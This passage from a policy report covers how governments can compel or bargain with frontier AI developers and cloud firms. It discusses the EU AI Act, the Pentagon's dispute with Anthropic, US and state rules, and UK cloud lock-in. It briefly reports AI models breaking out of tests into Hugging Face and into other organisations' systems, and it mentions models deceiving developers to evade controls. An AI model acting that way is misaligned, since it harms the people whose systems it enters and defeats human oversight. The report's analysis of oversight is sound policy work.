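Theft is another reason to limit the number of users. Glasswing partners use Mythos through a cloud service and do not hold its weights, but a spy could steal a partner's login or, worse, its list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic therefore required new partners to meet security standards first. The Commerce Department also worried that the models might reach military or intelligence users in hostile countries.

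These arguments justify withholding Mythos from the public better than they justify withholding it from a national cybersecurity agency, whose job is to defend. Still, Anthropic could hardly have given every government access. It names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. Any state that received the model for defence could also have used it to attack, so anyone who restricts such a model has to decide which governments to trust.

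Critics object that those left out have no say in the decision. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico that it was deeply concerning for companies rather than regulators to decide how to handle such risks. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, complains that ENISA had to spend weeks asking a private American company for permission to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. Moving the decision to the US government would not give Europeans a say, because the commerce secretary does not answer to European voters.

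Anthropic itself decided in June when its safeguards were strong enough for a release. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model with Mythos-level hacking skills to everyone. A week later, after British and American testers had examined its new safeguards, it judged them sufficient and released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos.

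The company's selection criteria also favoured organisations that many people depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A small country's tax or health system would never qualify by that measure, even though its failure could stop the whole state from functioning. Small states might still benefit indirectly, because many of the partners make software that governments use.

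The United States did not have to accept the limits that applied to others. Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped America's National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, agreed to use it only for defence. Chatham House also argues that denying allies and their safety institutes access to such models leaves the United States less prepared for an international crisis, because fewer people are gathering evidence about the risks.

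Anthropic has acknowledged some of these objections. In April it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run projects like Glasswing. In June it said the US government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would give American companies clearer rights, but it might not give foreign governments any.

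In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with a programme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and it now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on similar terms (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). An agency that Anthropic did not invite in April can now apply, but Anthropic still decides whether to accept it.

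## What can governments compel AI developers to do or disclose?

Most governments could only ask for access to Mythos, but a few can do more. The European Union can fine a developer or bar it from a large market, the United States can give orders to companies based there, and California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on their own safety work.

### The European Union's powers

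The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and give certain information to regulators and to businesses that build on them. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission that they are developing one, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as attacks on computer networks and loss of control over the model. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, notes that models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

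For the first year the Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers.

| Part of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
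| Article 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as a sequence. The office first asks for documents. It can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require changes. A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The developer can be fined solely for refusing to answer, giving a misleading answer or denying access.

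Article 92 lets the European Commission demand much more than the British institute can. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond, so that the developer can't delay the testers with a slow connection. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the tests, because the developer could use them to find out what the officials were looking for and train its next model to pass.

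In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers in September that Brussels could even recall models. But recalling a widely used model would affect European hospitals and companies roughly as the American order did in June. The threat is more believable for a model that nobody in Europe relies on yet, or one with a close substitute. Fines are more believable still, because they cost European users nothing directly. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

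### The first requests, and a dispute about testing

The Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's practices without using formal powers, but it soon moved to formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

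The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which may sound more optional than it is. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a draft revision of the Act let companies ignore a "simple request" about an AI system, but they risked a fine if they sent distorted data. That draft covered finished systems, not the models inside them. For models, Christoph reads Article 91 as allowing fines for not responding too.

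Two incidents in the summer then led the AI Office to seek information from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen said in October that the office was asking developers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, how they monitor use, and security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Developers publish little on these subjects, so the office could learn a good deal from the requests.

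On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any EU-based organisation.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both intrusions began in internal tests. On this reading, a developer has to tell the AI Office about the product it sells but not about its internal experiments. The exemption makes sense because few companies would do risky but useful research in Europe if every failed experiment could lead to a fine.

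People familiar with the European Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, and a model's escape from a test suggests that this risk was poorly assessed. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the dangers that developers must address.

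The strength of either argument probably depends on the model. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. It therefore fits one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI never intended to release it, but it fits a model already on sale in Europe much less well. Under Article 2(8), the exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is not obviously one. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has least power over unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous. Laws against hacking would still apply to the intrusions even if the AI Act did not.

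Earlier European cases suggest this one will take time. When the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months and against several other companies later. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks the platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions.

### Early access for the US government

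The leading Western developers are based in the United States, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer can in principle decline to give access and still release its model.

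*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice. In the same month as the executive order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with an export-control letter. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models may well treat a request as an order.

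Two episodes are weak evidence of a settled system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious. An ordinary licensing law would give companies protections they lack here, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right to appeal. The informal version lets officials respond quickly to a danger that no legislature foresaw, but also lets them favour or punish a company without explaining why.

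Outsiders know little about how the Trump administration's AI testing framework operates. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that in July technology companies and policy groups were complaining of a lack of transparency, and that civilian and intelligence agencies appeared not to be coordinating their work. In early November the government was still withholding details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

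The government has sound reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of the tests would help developers prepare for them, and classified intelligence may explain why officials worry about a particular ability. But neither reason requires the government to hide who makes the decision or how long it may take. As long as that information stays secret, a developer that has been through the process knows more about American policy than Congress or an allied government does.

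The European Commission also withholds information. Virkkunen did not name the companies when announcing the requests in Dublin, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU. Investigators often have to be discreet while a case is open, but the Commission has published what it may demand and how a company can respond. For instance, a developer facing a possible fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

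### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a government can compel a developer based in its own country. American forces had used Claude since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

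In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive three days to accept the term, and the company refused (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, citing the court's opinion). President Trump and Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

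The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the department required the company to keep supplying them for up to six months. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in treating a product as a threat to national security while insisting on its delivery. An orderly withdrawal can justify some delay, since cutting off a tool in the middle of military operations might have been riskier than keeping it, but the delay also shows that the department still needed Claude and could not stop using it immediately.

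In September, Pentagon officials planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a Korean account of a BBC report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It had aimed to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, the data company Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI instead. The world's richest military therefore took about seven months to leave one AI supplier, despite having at least three domestic alternatives and a strong political motive to hurry.

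Other parts of the American government still wanted Anthropic's Mythos. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that civilian agencies were clamouring for it in June, while the White House gave them no guidance on whether they could use it. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly used it. An AI developer whose product rivals cannot quite match has some protection even from its own government.

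Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation in the case before her. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of reasons as "slim". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

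On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held by two votes to one that a 2018 procurement law allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems for now, but it has lost in court over its wider campaign against the company.

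The government's supporters think a military supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the California decision underrated the uncertainty such a veto creates for the armed forces. The concern is reasonable because commanders need to know in advance what a tool will do. But if the Pentagon disliked a supplier's terms, it could simply have bought from someone else, and barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic went much further.

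At the appeal hearing, one judge also worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On this reasoning, a government's inability to know how a model will behave becomes a legal reason to exclude its supplier. The same reasoning would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, since nobody can fully predict those either.

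The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a home state can punish a developer and eventually replace it. But the Pentagon did not get the terms it demanded, even though it could threaten Anthropic with far more than any foreign ministry can.

### What developers must report in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) considers this milder approach more politically realistic than stricter regulation. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

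California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. Governments otherwise depend on leaks and voluntary disclosure for this information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

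The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office within New York's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size would have little effect on a company that earns billions, but a finding that it had lied to a regulator might worry its customers and investors.

A foreign government can read everything developers publish under these laws, at no cost. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the published documents deserve somewhat more trust than marketing material. A ministry could check whether a supplier promises to test a model again after a major update, and write that promise into its contract. It could also compare the frameworks of two suppliers before choosing one. Developers may remove trade secrets and security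 details before publishing, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why.

The confidential incident reports would be more useful, but foreign governments have no right to them. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The state may share them with its own agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention other countries. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary might show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would come too late for a government that needed to protect its hospitals from a particular model.

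The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a test, might not have to be reported. For such cases, the EU's power to ask its own questions is more useful than a fixed list of reportable events. Congress could also override both state laws, and foreign governments would then lose access to the filings without having had a say.

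### A right to ask and the ability to judge

Suppose the AI Office asks a developer whether its test environments are secure, and receives 200 pages describing firewalls and permissions. A lawyer can establish that the developer answered every question by the deadline, but it takes an engineer to notice that a true answer omits something important, such as a server that can still download software from the internet or an older test environment that the description doesn't cover.

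The AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety and can call on its Scientific Panel, whose 60 members serve two-year terms and mostly work in universities. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, which suggests that the office wanted help with these questions. The Commission can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This guards against bias, but it may also rule out some of the people who know frontier models best, and Christoph already finds few qualified evaluators in the field.

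Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this kind of ability before they attempt detailed regulation, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They think governments should spend almost without limit on it, since the cost is small compared with what advanced AI might do to a society. Their advice suits the United States or the EU, but a small country could follow it only by taking money from schools or clinics.

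A state with neither a large market nor a resident developer could copy Article 92 into its own law, but a developer might leave the market rather than hand over its weights, and some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. The state has more control over its own purchases. A ministry can refuse to sign unless the supplier promises to report relevant incidents promptly, and it can ask for the answers the company has already given to the European Commission. The company may refuse because those answers contain business secrets, but it can't object that preparing them would be too much work. If a model breaks into a computer on the state's territory, the police can investigate under ordinary hacking laws, although they may need American help to get evidence from a company in California.

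## What does reliance on a few cloud firms do to a government's bargaining position?

A government with little power to regulate its suppliers can still bargain with them as a customer. But in 2024 a paper from the Cabinet Office's digital unit warned that lock-in was weakening the British government's negotiating power, despite its staff and spending, which should help it bargain. Britain has about 28,000 officials in digital and data jobs, and its public bodies are among the twenty biggest customers of most cloud companies that gave figures to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator.

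In a paper reported by Data Center Dynamics, the consultant Chris Nesbitt-Smith predicted that within a decade the public sector might no longer be able to negotiate favourable terms. He estimated that AWS and Microsoft each received about 45% of the government's cloud spending. The paper circulated among officials but was not government policy. Nesbitt-Smith had a reason to stress the problem, because the paper also argued for his own solution, a central marketplace of ready-made cloud systems. But the government's auditors soon reached a similar conclusion.

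### A customer that cannot add up its own spending

The 15 officials who manage the UK government's relationships with its 19 strategic digital suppliers lack the data to take full advantage of the government's buying power, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025). They know too little about what departments plan to buy, and have very little information on how suppliers performed under earlier contracts. The report puts public sector spending on digital technology at £14 billion a year or more, based on outside estimates because the government could not supply a more precise figure.

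Estimates of cloud spending vary even more. Public bodies bought £363 million of hosting in 2022–23 through G-Cloud, the government's main online catalogue for cloud services. The Government Digital Service's *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025) puts total cloud spending at more than £1 billion a year. Computer Weekly found that £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers in 2023/24, according to The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026). These figures count different things. The £9.9 billion, for instance, may include Microsoft's office software and much else that resellers sell besides cloud services.

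The 95% figure for public bodies that buy hyperscale cloud comes from the same analysis. Counting software that runs on those clouds raises the share to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations. These percentages don't measure how heavily each body depends on the cloud, because a council that stores a few files on AWS counts as much as the tax authority.

A cloud company knows what each department pays it and how fast the department's use is growing. The government does not know this for every department, so it cannot convincingly offer a supplier all of the next five years' growth in return for a lower price, or threaten to place half of that growth elsewhere.

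The government bargains collectively to some extent. It has agreements with six large suppliers, including AWS, Microsoft and Google, that set minimum terms for every public body. Departments qualify however little they spend, and they can negotiate better terms. One public customer told the CMA that the newest agreements were better overall than earlier ones. But the Cabinet Office admitted that poor data made the effect of its own policies hard to measure, according to the CMA's *Appendix K* on public procurement.

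Departments also choose their own cloud provider. Through G-Cloud they can buy a pre-approved service without asking rival suppliers to bid. A newer scheme, Cloud Compute 2, requires a competition, but officials told the CMA that departments still preferred G-Cloud. Smaller cloud companies complain that this preference favours the largest providers. The CMA provisionally found no evidence of this in an earlier version of *Appendix K*, from January 2025, and attributed the lead of AWS and Microsoft to wider features of the market. Most cloud companies it spoke to said that public-sector customers already held competitive tenders.

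A department can weaken its own bargaining position without any pressure from the supplier. After signing a contract, it often has few people left to manage the work. Commercial teams make most of the decisions about digital purchases, and several chief digital officers told the auditors that their departments could exclude them from giving advice. When specialists insisted on features that would make a system easier to maintain, commercial teams sometimes removed those features as "savings".

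The Government Digital Service has begun collecting cloud bills from across the public sector to build "a central picture of the total usage", a phrase quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. The government has also started work on a centre of expertise in digital buying. Better data would help the government negotiate its next contract, but departments already have years of software and records on their current clouds.

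### How a service becomes hard to move

Suppose a department builds a benefits system on AWS. If it rents only basic machines and installs its own software on them, it can set up much the same system on another cloud. But AWS also offers ready-made databases, security monitoring, and tools that start more machines when demand rises. These save the department's engineers a lot of work, but each has its own commands and settings, and a rival's version may work differently or not exist. The engineers write their code around AWS's tools, so they would have to rewrite and retest that code to move the system.

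Access rules add to the work of moving between clouds. A benefits system needs to record which official or program may read each file, and every cloud has its own way of doing this. A mistake in translating the rules could expose claimants' data or stop payments. Departments therefore have reason to be cautious about moving, which benefits their current supplier even if it has done nothing improper.

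Cloud companies have also charged egress fees, which customers pay to move data out. At an assumed price of 5 pence per gigabyte, removing a million gigabytes would cost £50,000, which a large department could easily pay once. But a department that keeps records on one cloud and analyses them on another pays each time it moves data between them. The fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total bill. The CMA's *Appendix O* suggests that some customers may not have described egress fees as decisive because they also faced other barriers.

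Software licences can steer a customer towards one cloud. Many organisations need Windows Server or Microsoft's database software, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud or a rival's. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for these products than it charges its own cloud customers. The rival must then charge its customers more or accept a lower profit. A department may choose Microsoft's cloud because of software it bought years earlier, even if another cloud would suit it better.

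Committed-spend discounts also give customers an incentive to stay. A customer promises to spend a certain amount over several years and pays less for each service. Ofcom warned in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that the structure of these discounts encouraged customers to use a single provider. In 2025 the CMA accepted that the discounts influence where customers place their work, but it found that rivals could profitably compete against them and concluded that they did not harm competition in their current form.

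Staff experience can also tie a department to its supplier. A team that knows only AWS will find its next project easier on AWS. Some suppliers provide free training in their own products, which improves a department's skills but also increases its dependence on the supplier. *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud*, government guidance updated in September 2026, advises departments to keep some knowledge of competing systems.

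Less than 1% of British cloud customers switch provider each year, and none of the public-sector customers interviewed by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had experience of switching. Low switching can also mean that customers are satisfied, but many told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits. That is a sensible reason to stay, but it puts them in a weak position to negotiate.

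The guidance tells departments that lock-in is sometimes worth accepting. A specialised service, such as a large language model, may save enough work to justify using it even if it would be hard to replace. Departments should estimate the time and cost of leaving before they commit. Some organisations update these estimates by rebuilding an important component on another cloud. This costs money, but a department that has done it no longer has to rely on the supplier's view of how hard a move would be, and it can credibly threaten to leave.

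AI could weaken lock-in. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering needed to switch clouds, at least somewhat. But AI could also give customers a new reason to stay with the cloud that offers the best models. In 2025 the CMA found that AI had only a limited influence on customers' choice of cloud, but expected its influence to grow.

### Market power and the choice of remedy

AWS and Microsoft each have 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google has 5–10%. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. Prices had both risen and fallen, so the evidence of harm came from high profits and weak competition, not from a general rise in prices.

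The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year in total. This was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge. Under the same assumption, a public sector that spends £1 billion on cloud services would overpay by about £48 million. A government could afford that, so the strongest reason to worry about lock-in may be the loss of control over essential services rather than the price.

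The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose binding rules on a powerful technology company's conduct. In March 2026 the board decided not to investigate either company's cloud business for that status. It instead accepted voluntary commitments, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Doug Gurr, the CMA's chair and a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

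| Barrier | What AWS and Microsoft agreed in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fees for leaving | Free transfer of data for at least 180 days, even if a customer moves only one service |
| Fees for using several clouds | Data transfers at cost |
| Connections | Direct links between their data centres and to Google's |
| Missing technical features | A process through which customers and rivals can request them |
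| Microsoft's licences | No material progress |

Both companies also agreed to tell the CMA how many customers use the new arrangements, information that only the suppliers would otherwise have.

The voluntary approach was quicker than a formal investigation, which takes about nine months and must end before the CMA can impose rules. But the companies conceded little beyond what they were already giving up elsewhere. The EU's Data Act had set similar requirements on data transfers, and Microsoft had partly applied them in Britain since September 2025. The CMA reported no material progress on licensing, where it thought Microsoft's conduct held back its main rivals. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, considers whether the regulator is underusing its new powers.

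*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had carried out much of the plan by October 2026. They had dropped switching fees and begun linking their data centres to their rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted both firms to make it easier to manage users' access across clouds and to build systems that can move between clouds. In November, it asked engineers to submit evidence on these issues by 3 December (*U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, EconoTimes, 2026). It will review progress again in spring 2027 and could still open a full cloud investigation. Nobody has yet published evidence that more customers are switching.

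In October the CMA used its formal powers to propose designating Microsoft as having strategic market status (SMS) in business software, including Windows, Office and its databases. One of the first things it wants to examine is how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open and work with others. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, puts the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year (Adshead, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, 2026). Google would gain from a ruling against Microsoft, so the estimate deserves some caution.

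In July Britain named Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Financial regulators can now demand information from them and make them test their resilience. A ministry that runs benefits or hospitals on the same clouds gets no such rights from this scheme and has to negotiate for them in its contract.

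Easier switching helps with price and outages, but most departments would probably move from one American company to another. The CMA says decisions about technological sovereignty belong to the government, but in September it linked reliance on a few global suppliers to bargaining power and control over critical technology, and cited the June suspension of Anthropic's models as an acute example (CMA's *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026)).

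### A British data centre under American law

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the provider stores it.

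A ministry that insists on a data centre in London gets less protection than it might expect. British law applies to the building and what happens inside it, but if the cloud provider's American parent company can retrieve the files, an American court can order it to do so. Using a European company doesn't always avoid the problem, because one that does enough business in the United States may also come under American jurisdiction.

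The CLOUD Act concerns evidence in criminal cases, and investigators who want the contents of messages generally need a judge to approve a warrant, so American officials cannot use it to browse foreign ministries' files at will. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. American intelligence agencies, however, have collected foreigners' communications from American companies under a separate law that does not require a warrant for each target.

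At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement in June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, the legal and public affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded. A year earlier, the company had told Scottish police bodies that it could not guarantee the sovereignty of police data on its cloud, according to Computer Weekly.

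Both parts of Carniaux's answer matter to a negotiator. The company's record suggests that the risk in any one year is low, though secrecy orders can prevent a provider from telling a customer about a request. But a contract cannot remove the risk, because the company must obey a court order in its home country even if it has promised a ministry otherwise.

Encryption offers better protection for stored files. If the ministry alone has the key, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for archives and backups but is harder for a chatbot or payments system, which normally has to process readable data. Some suppliers also sell "sovereign" clouds with separate staff or ownership, and how much these help depends on who can still access the system.

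A government that holds its own encryption keys could still be unable to use its records if sanctions or an export order barred its supplier from providing the service. The location of the data centre makes little difference to this risk, since the company can disable an account remotely.

### Who cut off service, and on whose authority?

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred Americans and American companies from providing services to Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

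Microsoft disputes part of this account, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the official, and how much choice the court had. The decision behind the disconnection clearly came from the US government. In October 2025, Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source product from Germany.

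Microsoft itself decided to cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry in 2025. In August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit in the ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued.

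Smith said Microsoft had not read the customer's data. The company found support for parts of the report in its own business records, including evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal about what a government is doing without opening its files. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the story, so it either had not looked closely at these records or had not understood what they meant.

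The restriction may not have hurt the unit much. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use AWS. Israel also has a separate cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021. According to the same three outlets, that contract forbids the companies to restrict how Israeli agencies use their services. It also reportedly requires them to alert Israel, through a coded payment, if a foreign court obtains Israeli data under a secrecy order. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the reporting is right, a government with skilled negotiators and several competing bidders obtained promises that few others have, though it is unclear whether the companies would keep them if Washington directly ordered otherwise.

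After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, much as a government can depend on a cloud firm. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea to support an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later corrected this because coverage there had not been active.

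Reuters reported a second episode in July 2025. It said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In either version, the decision lay with the owner of a private company and not with the US government, which was arming Ukraine at the time.

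The US government became more involved from 2023, when the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest example of one government using another's dependence on a supplier to seek an unrelated concession.

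Two of these customers were armed forces at war and the third was a court that the American president regarded as hostile, so none was much like a British ministry. An ally in peacetime faces a much smaller risk that someone will deliberately cut off its cloud services. But even a small risk can affect negotiations if the loss would be severe. A trade minister whose tax system runs on American clouds has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Washington, even if no one there has made a threat.

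### The suppliers' case

AWS says that government departments save up to 60% by using its cloud. That is the best case, and AWS has not published the comparison behind it in a form that a ministry could check. The general argument that the cloud saves money is stronger, because a hyperscaler can spread the cost of data centres, engineers and security teams over many customers. The CMA agrees that larger providers have lower average costs, and customers told it that the cloud had advantages over running their own machines. British spending on cloud services grew by almost 30% a year between 2020 and 2024, mostly from customers who could have kept their existing systems.

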